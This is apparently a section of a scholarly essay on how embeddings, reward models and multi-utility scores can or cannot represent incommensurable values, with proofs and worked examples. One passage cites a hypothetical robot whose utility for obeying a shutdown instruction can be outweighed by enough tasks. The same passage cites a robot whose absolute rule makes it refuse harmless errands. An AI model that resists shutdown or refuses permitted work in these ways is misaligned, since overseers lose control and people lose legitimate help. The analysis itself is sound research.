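Many later models also add a relation vector, after first transforming the head and tail. Seyed Mehran Kazemi and David Poole proved in 2018 that the whole family has two further restrictions, which Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert set out:

1. If every item in a set bears a relation to itself, the relation is also symmetric and transitive within that set.
2. If one item bears a relation to everything in a set, and a second item bears it to anything in the set, the second item bears it to everything in the set.

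The first restriction rules out "at least as good as", because every option is at least as good as itself. If the model represents A+ as at least as good as A, it must also represent A as at least as good as A+.

The second prevents large improvements from mattering. Suppose staying is incommensurable with both a poor version of joining and a good one. A much better version of staying is incommensurable with the good version of joining but plainly better than the poor one. The model must make this better version of staying incommensurable with both. If head plus relation lands exactly on every item in a set, those items all share one position, so any head that reaches one of them reaches them all.

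Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert say these restrictions hold even with cut-offs, but Nayyeri and colleagues show that they disappear once the model allows some tolerance. For example, if each option has a single number between 0 and 10, and the relation and the cut-off are both 5, the triple holds exactly when the tail's number is at least as high as the head's, which is an ordinary ranking. Tolerance therefore fixes every TransE failure described so far except self-conflict and the all-or-nothing treatment of self-pairs.

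### What the repairs change

TransH gives each relation its own plane and projects the head and tail onto it before adding the relation vector. In an exact fit, kindness and loyalty can have different vectors as long as they have the same projection. But symmetry still forces the relation vector to zero, so honesty must share that projection, and the model treats all three values as conflicting with one another and with themselves. Allowing some error in the fit doesn't remove the self-conflict, for the same reason as in TransE. STransE can avoid it by transforming heads and tails with different matrices, so the two transformed vectors need not cancel out when an item is paired with itself.

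DistMult scores a triple by multiplying the head, relation and tail vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Swapping the head and tail does not change the score, so every relation is symmetric. This suits conflict, which runs both ways, but it means DistMult cannot represent A+ as better than A without also representing A as better than A+.

RotatE replaces addition with rotation. Each coordinate of an embedding is a point in a plane, and the relation rotates it by a fixed angle. Sun and colleagues show that a relation is symmetric if and only if every angle is 0 or 180 degrees. A 180-degree rotation moves honesty to a different point, so honesty need not conflict with itself, and a second rotation brings it back. But if honesty conflicts with both kindness and loyalty, an exact fit still gives kindness and loyalty the same embedding, because rotating honesty leads to only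 one point.

Here, though, allowing a tolerance solves the whole problem. On a circle of radius 1, put honesty at 0 degrees, kindness at 170 degrees and loyalty at 190 degrees. After a half-turn, honesty is 0.17 from both kindness and loyalty, kindness is 1.97 from loyalty, and every value is 2 from its own starting point. Any cut-off between 0.17 and 1.97 therefore gives exactly the conflicts in the small moral graph.

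ComplEx multiplies vectors of complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The real part of the relation vector produces a score that is the same in both directions, and the imaginary part produces one that changes sign when head and tail swap places. One model can therefore represent both "conflicts with" and "better than". SimplE can also represent both, without complex numbers. It uses DistMult's formula but gives each item one vector for when it is a head and another for when it is a tail. It trains the two vectors together by adding the reverse of every fact.

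| Model | Conflict without self-conflict | One-way relations |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | No | Yes |
| TransH | No | Yes |
| DistMult | Yes | No |
| RotatE | Yes, with tolerance if a value has several conflicts | Yes |
| ComplEx | Yes | Yes |
| SimplE | Yes | Yes |

### What full expressiveness guarantees

ComplEx and SimplE are fully expressive, which means that for any set of true triples and any separate set of false ones, some embedding with enough dimensions puts all the true triples on one side of the cut-offs and all the false ones on the other. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) also lists HolE and TuckER as fully expressive. These models can therefore represent a symmetric, irreflexive and non-transitive relation over any finite list of values or options.

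Full expressiveness guarantees only that a suitable embedding exists, and training may not find it. HolE is fully expressive, but *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* reports that an earlier study found surprisingly bad results for it on the symmetric relations in FB15k.

"Enough dimensions" may also mean nearly as many dimensions as there are items. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert point out that these models can predict missing facts because having few dimensions forces them to capture regularities. Too few dimensions lead to unwarranted inferences, but a model with too many may simply reproduce the graph it was given. Such an embedding could represent every listed option faithfully and still provide no information about how a new option compares.

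### Conflict in three dimensions

TransE's failures might suggest that any geometric model of conflict will need a great many dimensions. A small example shows otherwise. Number the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and score the pair numbered i and j by

(i − j)² − ½,

counting the two values as in conflict when the score is positive. Two different values always score at least ½, and a value paired with itself always scores −½. Every pair of distinct values conflicts, and no value conflicts with itself.

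This can be written as an embedding in which value i has the vector (1, i, i²). The score expands to i² − 2ij + j² − ½. Each term is a fixed weight times one coordinate from each vector, and swapping the vectors doesn't change the score, so the score is a symmetric bilinear form. DistMult can produce the same relation from the coordinates (1 + i², 1 − i², i), with a relation vector of (½, −½, −2) and a cut-off of ½.

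Three dimensions are enough for any number of values. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, prove that four or more values need at least three dimensions if the cut-off is zero. Two dimensions are enough if the values are placed at different points on a circle and two of them count as in conflict when their cosine is below a cut-off very close to one.

This example is of limited use for ethics, because its "conflict" amounts to being a different value. But the same idea works when conflicts are selective. Suppose honesty conflicts only with values 5 and 9. The formula

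−[(j − 5)² − ¼] × [(j − 9)² − ¼]

is positive when j is 5 or 9 and negative for every other whole number. When multiplied out, it has five coefficients, one for each of 1, j, j², j³ and j⁴. Those coefficients can be honesty's vector as a head, and the five powers of j can be value j's vector as a tail. By this method, as Alon and colleagues explain, 2Δ + 1 dimensions are enough if no value conflicts with more than Δ others. A thousand values with at most ten conflicts each would need no more than 21.

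### The limit that remains at any fixed dimension

A system with a fixed number of dimensions cannot represent every relation once there are enough items. For N items, there are 2^(N²) possible tables showing which items are related to which. Alon and colleagues show that d dimensions can produce at most 2^(d × N × log N) of these tables, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For most tables, the number of dimensions must therefore grow roughly in proportion to N / log N.

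The limit remains even if the embedding may get a fixed share of cases wrong. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, prove that a random table still almost always needs on the order of N / log² N dimensions. A similar problem affects judgments of the form "a is more like b than like c". *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves that with too few dimensions, accuracy on these judgments can fall towards 50%, which a single dimension can always reach.

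Weller and colleagues looked for this limit in real search systems with a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things a person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query, and together the queries cover nearly every possible pair from a set of 46 documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results. When the collection contained only those 46 documents, the best models found fewer than 60% of the right ones in their top two results.

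A lack of dimensions cannot explain that second failure. When Weller and colleagues fitted vectors directly to the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and the models had 1,024 or more. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of right documents in its top ten only from near zero to 2.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all the queries together, answered every query correctly.

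Later work attributes more of the problem to training. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) that, in theory, five dimensions are enough to make every pair of documents the answer to some query, in a collection of any size. But the gap between right and wrong answers may be tiny. For 100 documents, the gap their construction guarantees is less than a billionth, so the slightest change to a document could alter the results. For sets of k documents out of n, the widest possible gap requires on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, which grows very slowly with the size of the collection. Bangachev and colleagues also found that a different loss function, the sigmoid loss, produced working vectors in far fewer dimensions than the loss Weller and colleagues used. So the fitting procedure probably accounts for part of the difference Weller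 and colleagues found between theory and practice.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two causes. They kept each system's document vectors fixed and searched for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, the best query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, while the vectors that trained models produced rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, one model learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also proved that for some search tasks, a small network could give perfect results but a broad class of training methods would take exponentially long to find it.

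Training can also make particular items hard to find. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) measured how often search models ranked an item in the top 50 of 800 candidates when the query was about something related to it. Contriever, a widely used model, did so only about 11% of the time. The failures were concentrated in certain regions of the embedding space, which Taghavi and colleagues attribute to biases from training. Similarly, a moral embedding could be able to represent a conflict between two values, but a search might still fail to retrieve it.

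### Conflicts that depend on the situation

A triple holds only two items and a relation, but whether two values conflict often depends on the situation. Honesty and kindness conflict when a colleague asks for an opinion of his bad poem, but not when the poem is good.

Storing more pairs does not solve this. Suppose a man asks a friend to hide his gambling from his wife. Loyalty to the man conflicts with honesty and kindness towards his wife, which both favour telling her. Pairs can record that honesty and kindness conflict in some situation, and that each is part of a conflict in the gambling case. But the pairs would be the same if honesty and kindness conflicted with each other in the gambling case, so they don't show which values are on opposite sides in which situation.

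Database designers can handle this by reification, which means making a fact into an item of its own. The item "conflict 1" can appear in three triples:

- (conflict 1, involves, honesty)
- (conflict 1, involves, loyalty)
- (conflict 1, occurs in, the gambling case)

"Conflict 2" can do the same for kindness and loyalty, and "conflict 3" for honesty and kindness in the case of the bad poem. These triples keep the three conflicts apart and record where each one occurs.

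However, reification brings back TransE's original problem. In an exact fit, adding the vector for "involves" to the vector for "conflict 1" must give both honesty and loyalty, so the two values get the same vector. Replacing "involves" with "has first side" and "has second side" does not help, because the difference between the second value's vector and the first's must then be the same in every conflict. If loyalty is second in both gambling conflicts, honesty and kindness must have the same vector. But they are also the two sides of the poem conflict, so that difference must be zero, and loyalty must have the same vector too. Assigning the sides differently gives the same result. A fully expressive model can represent the reified triples without merging anything.

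Another solution is hyperedges, which link three or more items at once. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* notes that a graph with hyperedges cannot be written directly as triples. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert embed such relations by joining the items' vectors end to end. If honesty, kindness and a situation have ten coordinates each, together they make one point in a 30-dimensional space, and the relation is a region of that space. A simpler method replaces the relation's vector in DistMult's formula with the situation's vector. The score still stays the same when the two values are swapped, but it can be positive in one situation and negative in another.

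Concrete options such as "tell his wife" and "keep his secret" need this extra place less than abstract values do, because they already belong to a particular situation. For these options, the extra place could hold the covering consideration instead.

### Which limits come from geometry?

Only the counting limit applies to every embedding with a fixed number of dimensions. Values merge when a model requires an exact fit and each relation leads from a head to a single point. TransE makes values conflict with themselves because it adds the same vector to every item, and DistMult has trouble with "better than" because its formula ignores order. Situations go unrecorded because the triple format has no place for them, so a written list of triples would have the same problem.

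The counting limit is unlikely to matter for a list of values, because one dimension per value is enough to represent any table of conflicts among them. Fifty values, for example, need at most fifty dimensions. But the number of options is unlimited, so the limit would matter if incommensurability among them followed no pattern. In the student's case it seems to follow one, since the difficulty comes from what each option does for France and for his mother. If a few considerations like these determine how all the options compare, the number of dimensions needed depends on the number of considerations, not the number of options.

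## Why can a single score not represent incommensurable options?

Many systems that represent options as vectors then reduce each vector to one number, such as a utility, a reward or a distance from an ideal, and choose the option with the best number. This reduction loses incommensurability, however many coordinates the vectors had.

### One number per option gives a complete ranking

Suppose a score gives each option a real number, and one option is at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as high. Of any two real numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. So of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good, which makes the ranking complete. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2026) states that any preference a utility function represents in this way must be complete and transitive.

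A single score s cannot represent the small improvement pattern. Joining the Free French (A) is neither better nor worse than staying (B), so s(A) = s(B). Joining with a shorter wait (A+) is also neither better nor worse than staying, so s(A+) = s(B). Therefore s(A+) = s(A). But A+ is better than A, so s(A+) must be higher than s(A).

Neither more training nor stretching the scale can help, because the proof uses only the order of the numbers. The proof assumes that the pattern is real. If "better" ranks all options completely, as Regan thinks and as Dorr and colleagues also think, a single score could be faithful. The proof also covers only scores given to each option separately. ComplEx scores pairs of options, so it can represent relations that are not rankings.

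A single score can still be used to choose an acceptable option, even though it doesn't mirror the conflict. A Richter-Peleg representation gives equally good options the same score and a better option a higher score, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better option. Scores of 1 for A, 2 for A+, 1.5 for B and 2.5 for B+ meet this condition. Nobody can recover the original relation from these scores, because B can score higher than A whether staying is better than joining or incommensurable with it. But no option is better than the one with the highest score, so choosing that one is acceptable.

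### Distance from an ideal

Another common method places an ideal option in the space and ranks the others by their distance from it. Each option still gets a single number, as it would from a utility function.

Suppose the first coordinate measures what an option does for France, the second measures what it does for the student's mother, and the ideal is (10, 10). If joining is at (8, 2) and staying is at (2, 8), both are about 8.25 from the ideal, so the method ranks them equally. A slightly shorter wait moves joining to (8.1, 2), about 8.22 from the ideal, and joining then ranks higher. A different distance formula would change which options tie, but some small improvement would still break each tie. Ranking options by their cosine with a "goodness" direction has the same defect.

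### Ethics2vec and the assumed exchange rate

In *Ethics2vec*, Bontempi (2025) proposes representing the ethical trade-offs that machines make as vectors. He observes that people often find the relevant values incommensurable and argues that aligning human and artificial values requires a common space with a metric.

His simplest case is a machine with two possible actions, such as a car that brakes when a sensor score passes a threshold. A lower threshold makes the car brake for more pedestrians, but also for more harmless objects. Bontempi assumes that the designer chose the threshold with the lowest average loss. At that point, a tiny change in the threshold brings no net gain, so

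loss from a needless stop / loss from a missed pedestrian = (T / F) × (P / N),

where T and F are the rates at which correct stops and needless stops change as the threshold moves, and P and N are the shares of pedestrians and harmless objects. The car's vector is the pair (T, F).

Suppose a slightly lower threshold would make the car brake for one more of every hundred pedestrians and five more of every hundred harmless objects, and that harmless objects are ten times as common as pedestrians. The car would then make 50 extra needless stops for each extra pedestrian it avoided. If the designer thought the existing threshold was best, they must have counted missing a pedestrian as 50 times as bad as a needless stop.

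Bontempi simulated 20 such machines with different loss ratios and recovered the ratios from their behaviour. He extended the method to a car choosing its speed on a 250-kilometre trip with a four-hour limit. Here the vector records how quickly the risk of an accident and the risk of being late change with speed. It implies a relative weight for the two risks for each of ten driving styles.

The method can usefully expose a trade-off that a manufacturer has hidden. But it infers the user's values from the machine's trade-off by assuming that anyone who accepts the machine's behaviour is minimising a weighted sum of her own criteria. Bontempi imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in crowded Naples. He says a driver who accepts its style there implicitly gives human life a lower weight than the designers did. But she might also accept a more cautious car, without thinking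 either style better. The method would then assign her different exact weights for each car, though she may not have exact weights at all.

So the weighted sum removes incommensurability before the derivation produces any vector. The metric does not cause this, since one can measure the distance between two cars' trade-offs without assuming that the driver can rank every pair of outcomes. Some of Bontempi's examples also involve only different units, such as dollars, minutes and tonnes of carbon dioxide, and different units do not prevent a ranking.

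### A margin for close calls

A natural fix is to count one option as better only if its score is higher by more than some margin, and otherwise to count neither as better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a model of this kind for people who cannot tell similar options apart.

Suppose the margin is 1, and joining scores 0, staying 0.75 and joining with a shorter wait 1.5. The shorter wait makes joining better, because it raises the score by more than the margin. Staying is within the margin of both versions of joining, so the model doesn't rank it above or below either. The model therefore fits the one-sided pattern.

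The model fits this case only because the improvement is larger than the margin. If the shorter wait raised the score by just 0.1, the model would no longer count it as an improvement, although it clearly is one. A smaller margin would fix this, but the model would then treat fewer choices as hard. Benavoli and colleagues accordingly distinguish indecision between options that are too similar to tell apart from indecision caused by competing utilities. The student can easily tell joining from staying, so the student's indecision is not of the first kind.

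### Intervals instead of points

Gert's interval model, which counts one option as better only if its whole interval lies above the other's, failed the earlier example in which either option could improve slightly. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, gives a general proof, using a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa, each with or without a $100 bonus. Neither bonus settles which country to visit. For the student's options, the same pattern requires four inequalities between the low and high ends of the intervals:

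1. low(A+) > high(A), because A+ is better than A.
2. high(A) ≥ low(B+), because B+ is not better than A.
3. low(B+) > high(B), because B+ is better than B.
4. high(B) ≥ low(A+), because A+ is not better than B.

Taken in order, these inequalities imply that low(A+) is greater than itself, so no choice of intervals can work. The same proof rules out a score with a margin, because such a score is an interval model in which every interval has the same length.

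Rabinowicz thinks the model requires too much of an improvement. If reasonable people could value the Australian trip anywhere from 10 to 30, adding $100 should change the range to something like 11 to 31, not lift the whole range above 30. This suggests a weaker rule: one option is better than another if both ends of its interval are higher. If A runs from 2 to 8, B runs from 4 to 6, and each improvement adds 0.1 to both ends, then A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but every comparison between joining and staying remains open.

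The weaker rule succeeds because it uses two scores, one for each end of the range, and requires them to agree. One of its faults is that someone can still value the trip with the bonus at 20 and the same trip without it at 25, because the ranges overlap and do not record that the two values should rise and fall together.

Chang used fruit juice to show the other fault. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for taste. A mixture of any two might be better than both its ingredients but not better than the third juice. Under the weaker rule, three juices on a par must have intervals nested inside one another, such as 1 to 9 for apple, 2 to 8 for orange and 3 to 7 for pineapple. Anything better than both apple and pineapple must then reach at least 9 at the top and at least 3 at the bottom, so under this rule it is also better than orange. Chang showed that, under a few reasonable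 assumptions, no other interval rule allows parity.

### When one value trumps another

Trumping creates a different problem for a single score. If any amount of good for France outranked any amount of good for his mother, the student would compare the options by what they do for France and consider his mother only to break a tie. This is a lexicographic order, named after the way dictionaries order words, by the first letter that differs. It is complete and transitive, but a real-valued score may still be unable to represent it.

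Gorno and Monteiro give the standard proof. Suppose each option has an amount t of the first value and an amount w of the second, both between 0 and 1. An option with more of the first value always ranks higher, and the second value only breaks ties. For any t, the option (t, 1) is then better than (t, 0), so it must have a higher score, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different values of t cannot overlap, because every option with a larger t must score higher than every option with a smaller t. Each gap contains a rational number, so each t would have a different rational number. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so no single score can represent this ranking.

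The economist Gérard Debreu identified the general condition in 1954. A complete and transitive ranking can be represented by a score only if there is a countable set of options (one that can be listed first, second, third and so on) such that, whenever one option ranks above another, some member of the set ranks between them or ties with one of them. A finite set of options always meets this condition, since one can put the options in order and number them.

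*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for answers to legal questions. It compares answers first on whether they attempt the question when they should, then on faithfulness to the source, then on correctness, and finally on completeness. If each criterion has at most ten grades, writing the four grades in that order as the digits of one number gives a score that ranks answers the same way.

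A single score can fail when smaller values add up to outweigh one that should always take priority. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that should obey a shutdown instruction whatever else it could achieve. If each task is worth up to 40 points, a bonus of 100 for obeying outweighs two tasks but not always three. Enough tasks can outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus makes all obedient actions worth the same, so the robot can no longer choose the most useful of them.

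One proposed solution is a non-Archimedean utility, which drops the rule that enough small amounts add up to more than any large one, as they do with lengths. Each action gets two scores, one for obedience and one for usefulness. Usefulness matters only when actions tie on obedience, so no number of completed tasks can outweigh disobedience.

This gives strict priority without an exchange rate, but the ranking is still complete. The proof that a single score cannot fit the small improvement pattern applies to any scale that puts every two different values in order, including this one. Trumping makes tiny improvements more decisive, since an hour off the wait in Spain would settle the student's choice if it helped France at all. Strict priority also gives bad results under risk. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive out for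 coffee, because driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident.

### What a 50 per cent preference means

The most widely used single scores of this kind are in reward models. Developers train these on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use them to adjust a language model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual design adds a final layer that turns a network's vector into one number, the reward r. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets it out, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

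1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 4.6 points gives 99%.

A prediction of 50% can have several causes. People may think the options equally good, or they may find them incommensurable and pick one more or less at random. Half of them may firmly prefer joining while the other half firmly prefer staying. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal such a mixture. The model may also lack data. A variant described in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) can return exactly 50% when it has too few comparisons to rank a pair.

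Adding "tie" as a possible answer helps less than one might expect. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two classic extensions that make ties likely when rewards are close, which is a probabilistic version of the margin. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that the research behind these extensions treated a tie as a sign of near-equality. If joining and staying have the same reward, the extended models must predict a tie between A+ and B exactly as often as between A+ and A.

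*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people comparing two options answer "incomparable", a fourth choice separate from "equal". Its model makes that answer more likely when several utilities rank the two options differently. A single utility gives only one ranking, so "incomparable" gets the same score for every pair and can't show which choices are hard.

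### How forced choices hide the difference

Much of the information is missing from the training data anyway. Drago and colleagues say the usual practice is to discard pairs that people decline to rank. The legal project also discarded ties, keeping 1,220 of its 3,600 comparisons. Its rule left no pair incommensurable, but the discarded pairs were its only evidence that two answers could be equally good.

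More often, people have to choose one option. Benavoli and colleagues model someone with two competing utilities who chooses by adding them together, with a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next. Her choices look almost exactly like those of a person with one utility who makes random mistakes. A perfectly rational person seems unreliable because she has no way to say that neither option is better. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start".

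Suppose again that joining is at (8, 2) and staying is at (2, 8), and that the weight the student puts on France varies around an average of one half, with a standard deviation of 0.05. He would choose joining over staying half the time. With the shorter wait, at (8.1, 2), he would choose joining about 53% of the time, but he would always choose the shorter wait over the longer one. Repeated choices would therefore show that this is not an ordinary tie. A single label per pair would not show this, because "joining preferred to staying" looks the same whether he had a reason or was forced to pick.

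### Is a tiny shift harmless?

A defender of reward models might reply that this matters little, because if a small improvement raises the reward only slightly, the prediction moves from 50% to perhaps 50.1%, which is practically undecided.

But the same small rise must also account for the comparison between A+ and A. When A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives A+ the same chance of beating either. The table compares the student's forced choices with three versions of the model. The third uses the rewards that best fit his choices when each comparison appears equally often in the data.

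| Comparison | Student's forced choices | Tiny rise in reward | Large rise in reward | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| A+ chosen over A | 100% | 50.1% | 99% | 83% |
| A+ chosen over B | 53% | 50.1% | 99% | 70% |

If A+ scores only slightly higher than A, the scores represent the hard choice almost correctly but make the choice between A and A+ nearly a coin toss, even though A+ is obviously better. If A+ scores much higher, the scores capture that improvement but also make A+ decisively better than staying. The best fit spreads the error across the comparisons and introduces a spurious ranking in which staying is better than A and worse than A+.

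Other formulas have the same problem if the probability depends on the gap between two scores and rises with it. They all obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, their rate of choosing x over z must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The student's 100%, 50% and 53% break this rule. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) compares this and other principles with evidence about human choices.

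A system that simply takes the option with the highest reward will choose A+ over B every time, whether the predicted preference for A+ is 50.1% or 99%.

Another defence is that values lack a common unit but this doesn't affect choices. An online essay, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, recommends asking people which response is better for humanity, instead of scoring helpfulness and harmfulness separately and combining the scores. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is plainly better for humanity, even if the two values have no common measure. This is a good reason to state the covering consideration clearly. But the essay assumes that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only basic relations and that the choices in question are comparable, which is what is in dispute in the student's case.

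### Does pluralism rule out a utility function?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly that if Berlin was right about plural values, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function puts everything in one order and under pluralism there is no such order.

Pluralism alone does not show that a single score must fail, since a utility function can represent even a ranking in which one value always trumps another, if there are finitely many options. The argument needs the stronger claim that some options are incommensurable. If they are, Spizzirri is right that no single utility function can be faithful, because it will also rank pairs that have no ranking. "Consistent" is still the wrong word, since a Richter-Peleg score agrees with every true judgment that one option is better than another.

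The argument also does not rule out using several utility functions together, where one option counts as at least as good as another only if every function scores it at least as high. Spizzirri accepts that a system can represent plural values this way, but he objects that it must eventually act, and so must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person every time. In his view, a system that picks arbitrarily gives up the claim to be aligned with human values.

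That last step is doubtful. If joining and staying are incommensurable, the student makes no mistake by choosing either, and Chang thinks roughly the same is true of options on a par. Choosing also does not commit him to an exchange rate, since he could toss a coin without deciding how much of his mother's happiness a shorter wait in Spain is worth.

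## Do several separate scores solve the problem?

Rabinowicz points out in a footnote that even if single numbers can't represent incommensurable options, we could still give each option a vector of numbers, as an embedding already does. The methods in the last section failed to represent the student's choice as hard when they reduced each vector to one number. An obvious remedy is to skip that step and compare options one coordinate at a time.

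### Better on every score

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every coordinate and better on at least one. As before, the first coordinate is for France and the second is for the student's mother. If joining (A) is at (3, 1) and staying (B) is at (1, 3), the small improvements put A+ at (3.1, 1) and B+ at (1, 3.1).

A+ dominates A, and B+ dominates B. But neither version of joining dominates either version of staying, or vice versa, because both versions of joining do more for France and both versions of staying do more for his mother. If "better" means "dominates", two coordinates can represent the two-sided pattern that single scores, margins and Gert's intervals could not.

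Economists call the general form of this idea a multi-utility representation. It is a set of scores such that x is at least as good as y exactly when x scores at least as high as y on every one. Two options are equally good if they tie on every score, and incommensurable if each scores higher than the other on at least one.

Economists compare income distributions using several separate scores. Suppose three people share one country's income 60%, 20% and 20%, and three people in another country share theirs 50%, 40% and 10%. One score is the richest person's share, and another is the combined share of the richest two. The second country is more equal on the first score (50% against 60%) but less equal on the second (90% against 80%), so neither distribution is more equal overall. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, use the same figures for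 probabilities. They point out that a single measure of spread such as Shannon entropy is always consistent with the ordering these scores give but cannot fully represent it. The first distribution has an entropy of 0.950 and the second 0.943, so entropy ranks the first as more equal even though the ordering ranks neither above the other.

A suitable set of scores exists for any relation that is transitive and holds between every option and itself. To construct one, Hack and colleagues define a score for each option x that is 1 for every option at least as good as x and 0 for all others. If z is at least as good as y, then by transitivity z is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so z never scores lower than y. Conversely, if z never scores lower than y, then z has a 1 on the score defined for y, because y does, so z is at least as good as y.

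With one score per option, this is close to a lookup table, so most researchers study when the scores can be fewer or smoother. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) summarises the main results. Efe Ok showed that such scores exist under weak continuity conditions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok extended the approach to gambles, such as leaving for England when the journey may end in a Spanish camp. One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high on every score. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies when a well-behaved set of utilities can also give the better of two gambles a higher expected utility on every score.

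Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found the requirements "surprisingly weak" unless the set of scores must be finite. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, report that one of Evren and Ok's theorems is incorrect, but the construction above doesn't depend on it. The exception for finite sets matters more here because an embedding has finitely many coordinates.

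### How many scores does an order need?

The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings needed to reproduce it, where one option is above another exactly when it is higher in every ranking. The student's four options have order dimension two, because two rankings can represent them but one cannot.

In Chang's example of three fruit juices, a mixture of any two is better than both its ingredients but not better than the third juice. Representing this requires three separate scores. With only two, as with the two ends of an interval, some mixture would also rank above the third juice.

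The same example can require any number of scores. Take n juices and n blends, where blend 1 contains every juice except juice 1, blend 2 contains every juice except juice 2, and so on. Suppose each blend is better than every juice in it but not better than the one it leaves out. Some score must then put juice 1 above blend 1. That score cannot also put juice 2 above blend 2. Blend 2 contains juice 1, so it scores at least as high as juice 1, and blend 1 scores at least as high as juice 2 for the same reason. If juice 2 scored above blend 2, it would therefore score above juice 1, above blend 1, and above itself, which is impossible. The same is true of any two juices, so each juice needs its own score, and a hundred juices need a hundred scores. A hundred are also enough, because each score can record whether one of the juices is present.

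Dominance can therefore require many more dimensions than some other rules. The formula (i − j)² − ½, which represented conflict among any number of values in three dimensions, can also record which blends beat which juices, because it is positive exactly when the blend without juice i contains juice j. But unlike dominance, the formula does not ensure that "better" is transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better" is not transitive, and if he is right, dominance is the wrong rule. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) defends transitivity, as do most writers on the subject.

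### Learning the scores from choices

So far the example's author has chosen the coordinates. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, trained a neural network to find them from data on which options, possibly more than one, someone kept from each menu. A single utility handles such data badly. The model can keep a fixed number of options from every menu, such as the top three, or keep every option above a threshold, regardless of what else is on the menu. A Pareto-embedding instead gives each option several scores and predicts that the person will keep every option that no other option on the menu dominates.

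The training objective combines four penalties. One applies to every pair of a kept option a and another option b on the same menu, where a_k and b_k are their scores on coordinate k:

max(0, smallest value over k of (1 + b_k − a_k)).

This penalty is zero only if a scores at least one unit higher than b on some coordinate, so that b does not come close to dominating a. Another penalty applies to every rejected option r. For each other option b, the method adds up max(0, 1 + r_k − b_k) over the coordinates. The penalty is the smallest of these sums, so it is zero only if some option scores at least one unit higher than r on every coordinate. The remaining penalties keep options that were similar in the original data close together and pull all the vectors towards zero.

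Suppose the student keeps A+ and B from a menu of A+, A and B. The coordinates (3.1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3) already predict this choice correctly, but the first penalty is 0.9 and the second is 1.9, because A+ leads A by only 0.1 on one coordinate and ties it on the other. Training will therefore push A+ and A apart. Placing A at (10, 0), A+ at (11, 1), B at (0, 10) and B+ at (1, 11) would bring both penalties to zero and preserve the student's pattern, but the distance between A and A+ would no longer reflect how small the improvement is. If a hundred versions of joining were each slightly better than the last, and every neighbouring pair appeared on a menu, the series would have to stretch over at least 99 units on each coordinate.

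Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tested the method on 14 artificial problems, most of them with menus of ten options. They scored the model by averaging the share of kept options and the share of rejected options that it identified correctly. Random guessing would score 50%. The model did better than that on every problem and exceeded 90% on five. It used only two coordinates, even on problems with five underlying objectives, so some of its errors may come from having too few dimensions.

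In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) replaced the neural network with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. This lets the model estimate the uncertainty of each score. It clearly outperformed the neural network on ten problems of the same kind. They found that the network's scores often failed to fit even its training data, so the weakness lay in the training, not in the idea of separate scores.

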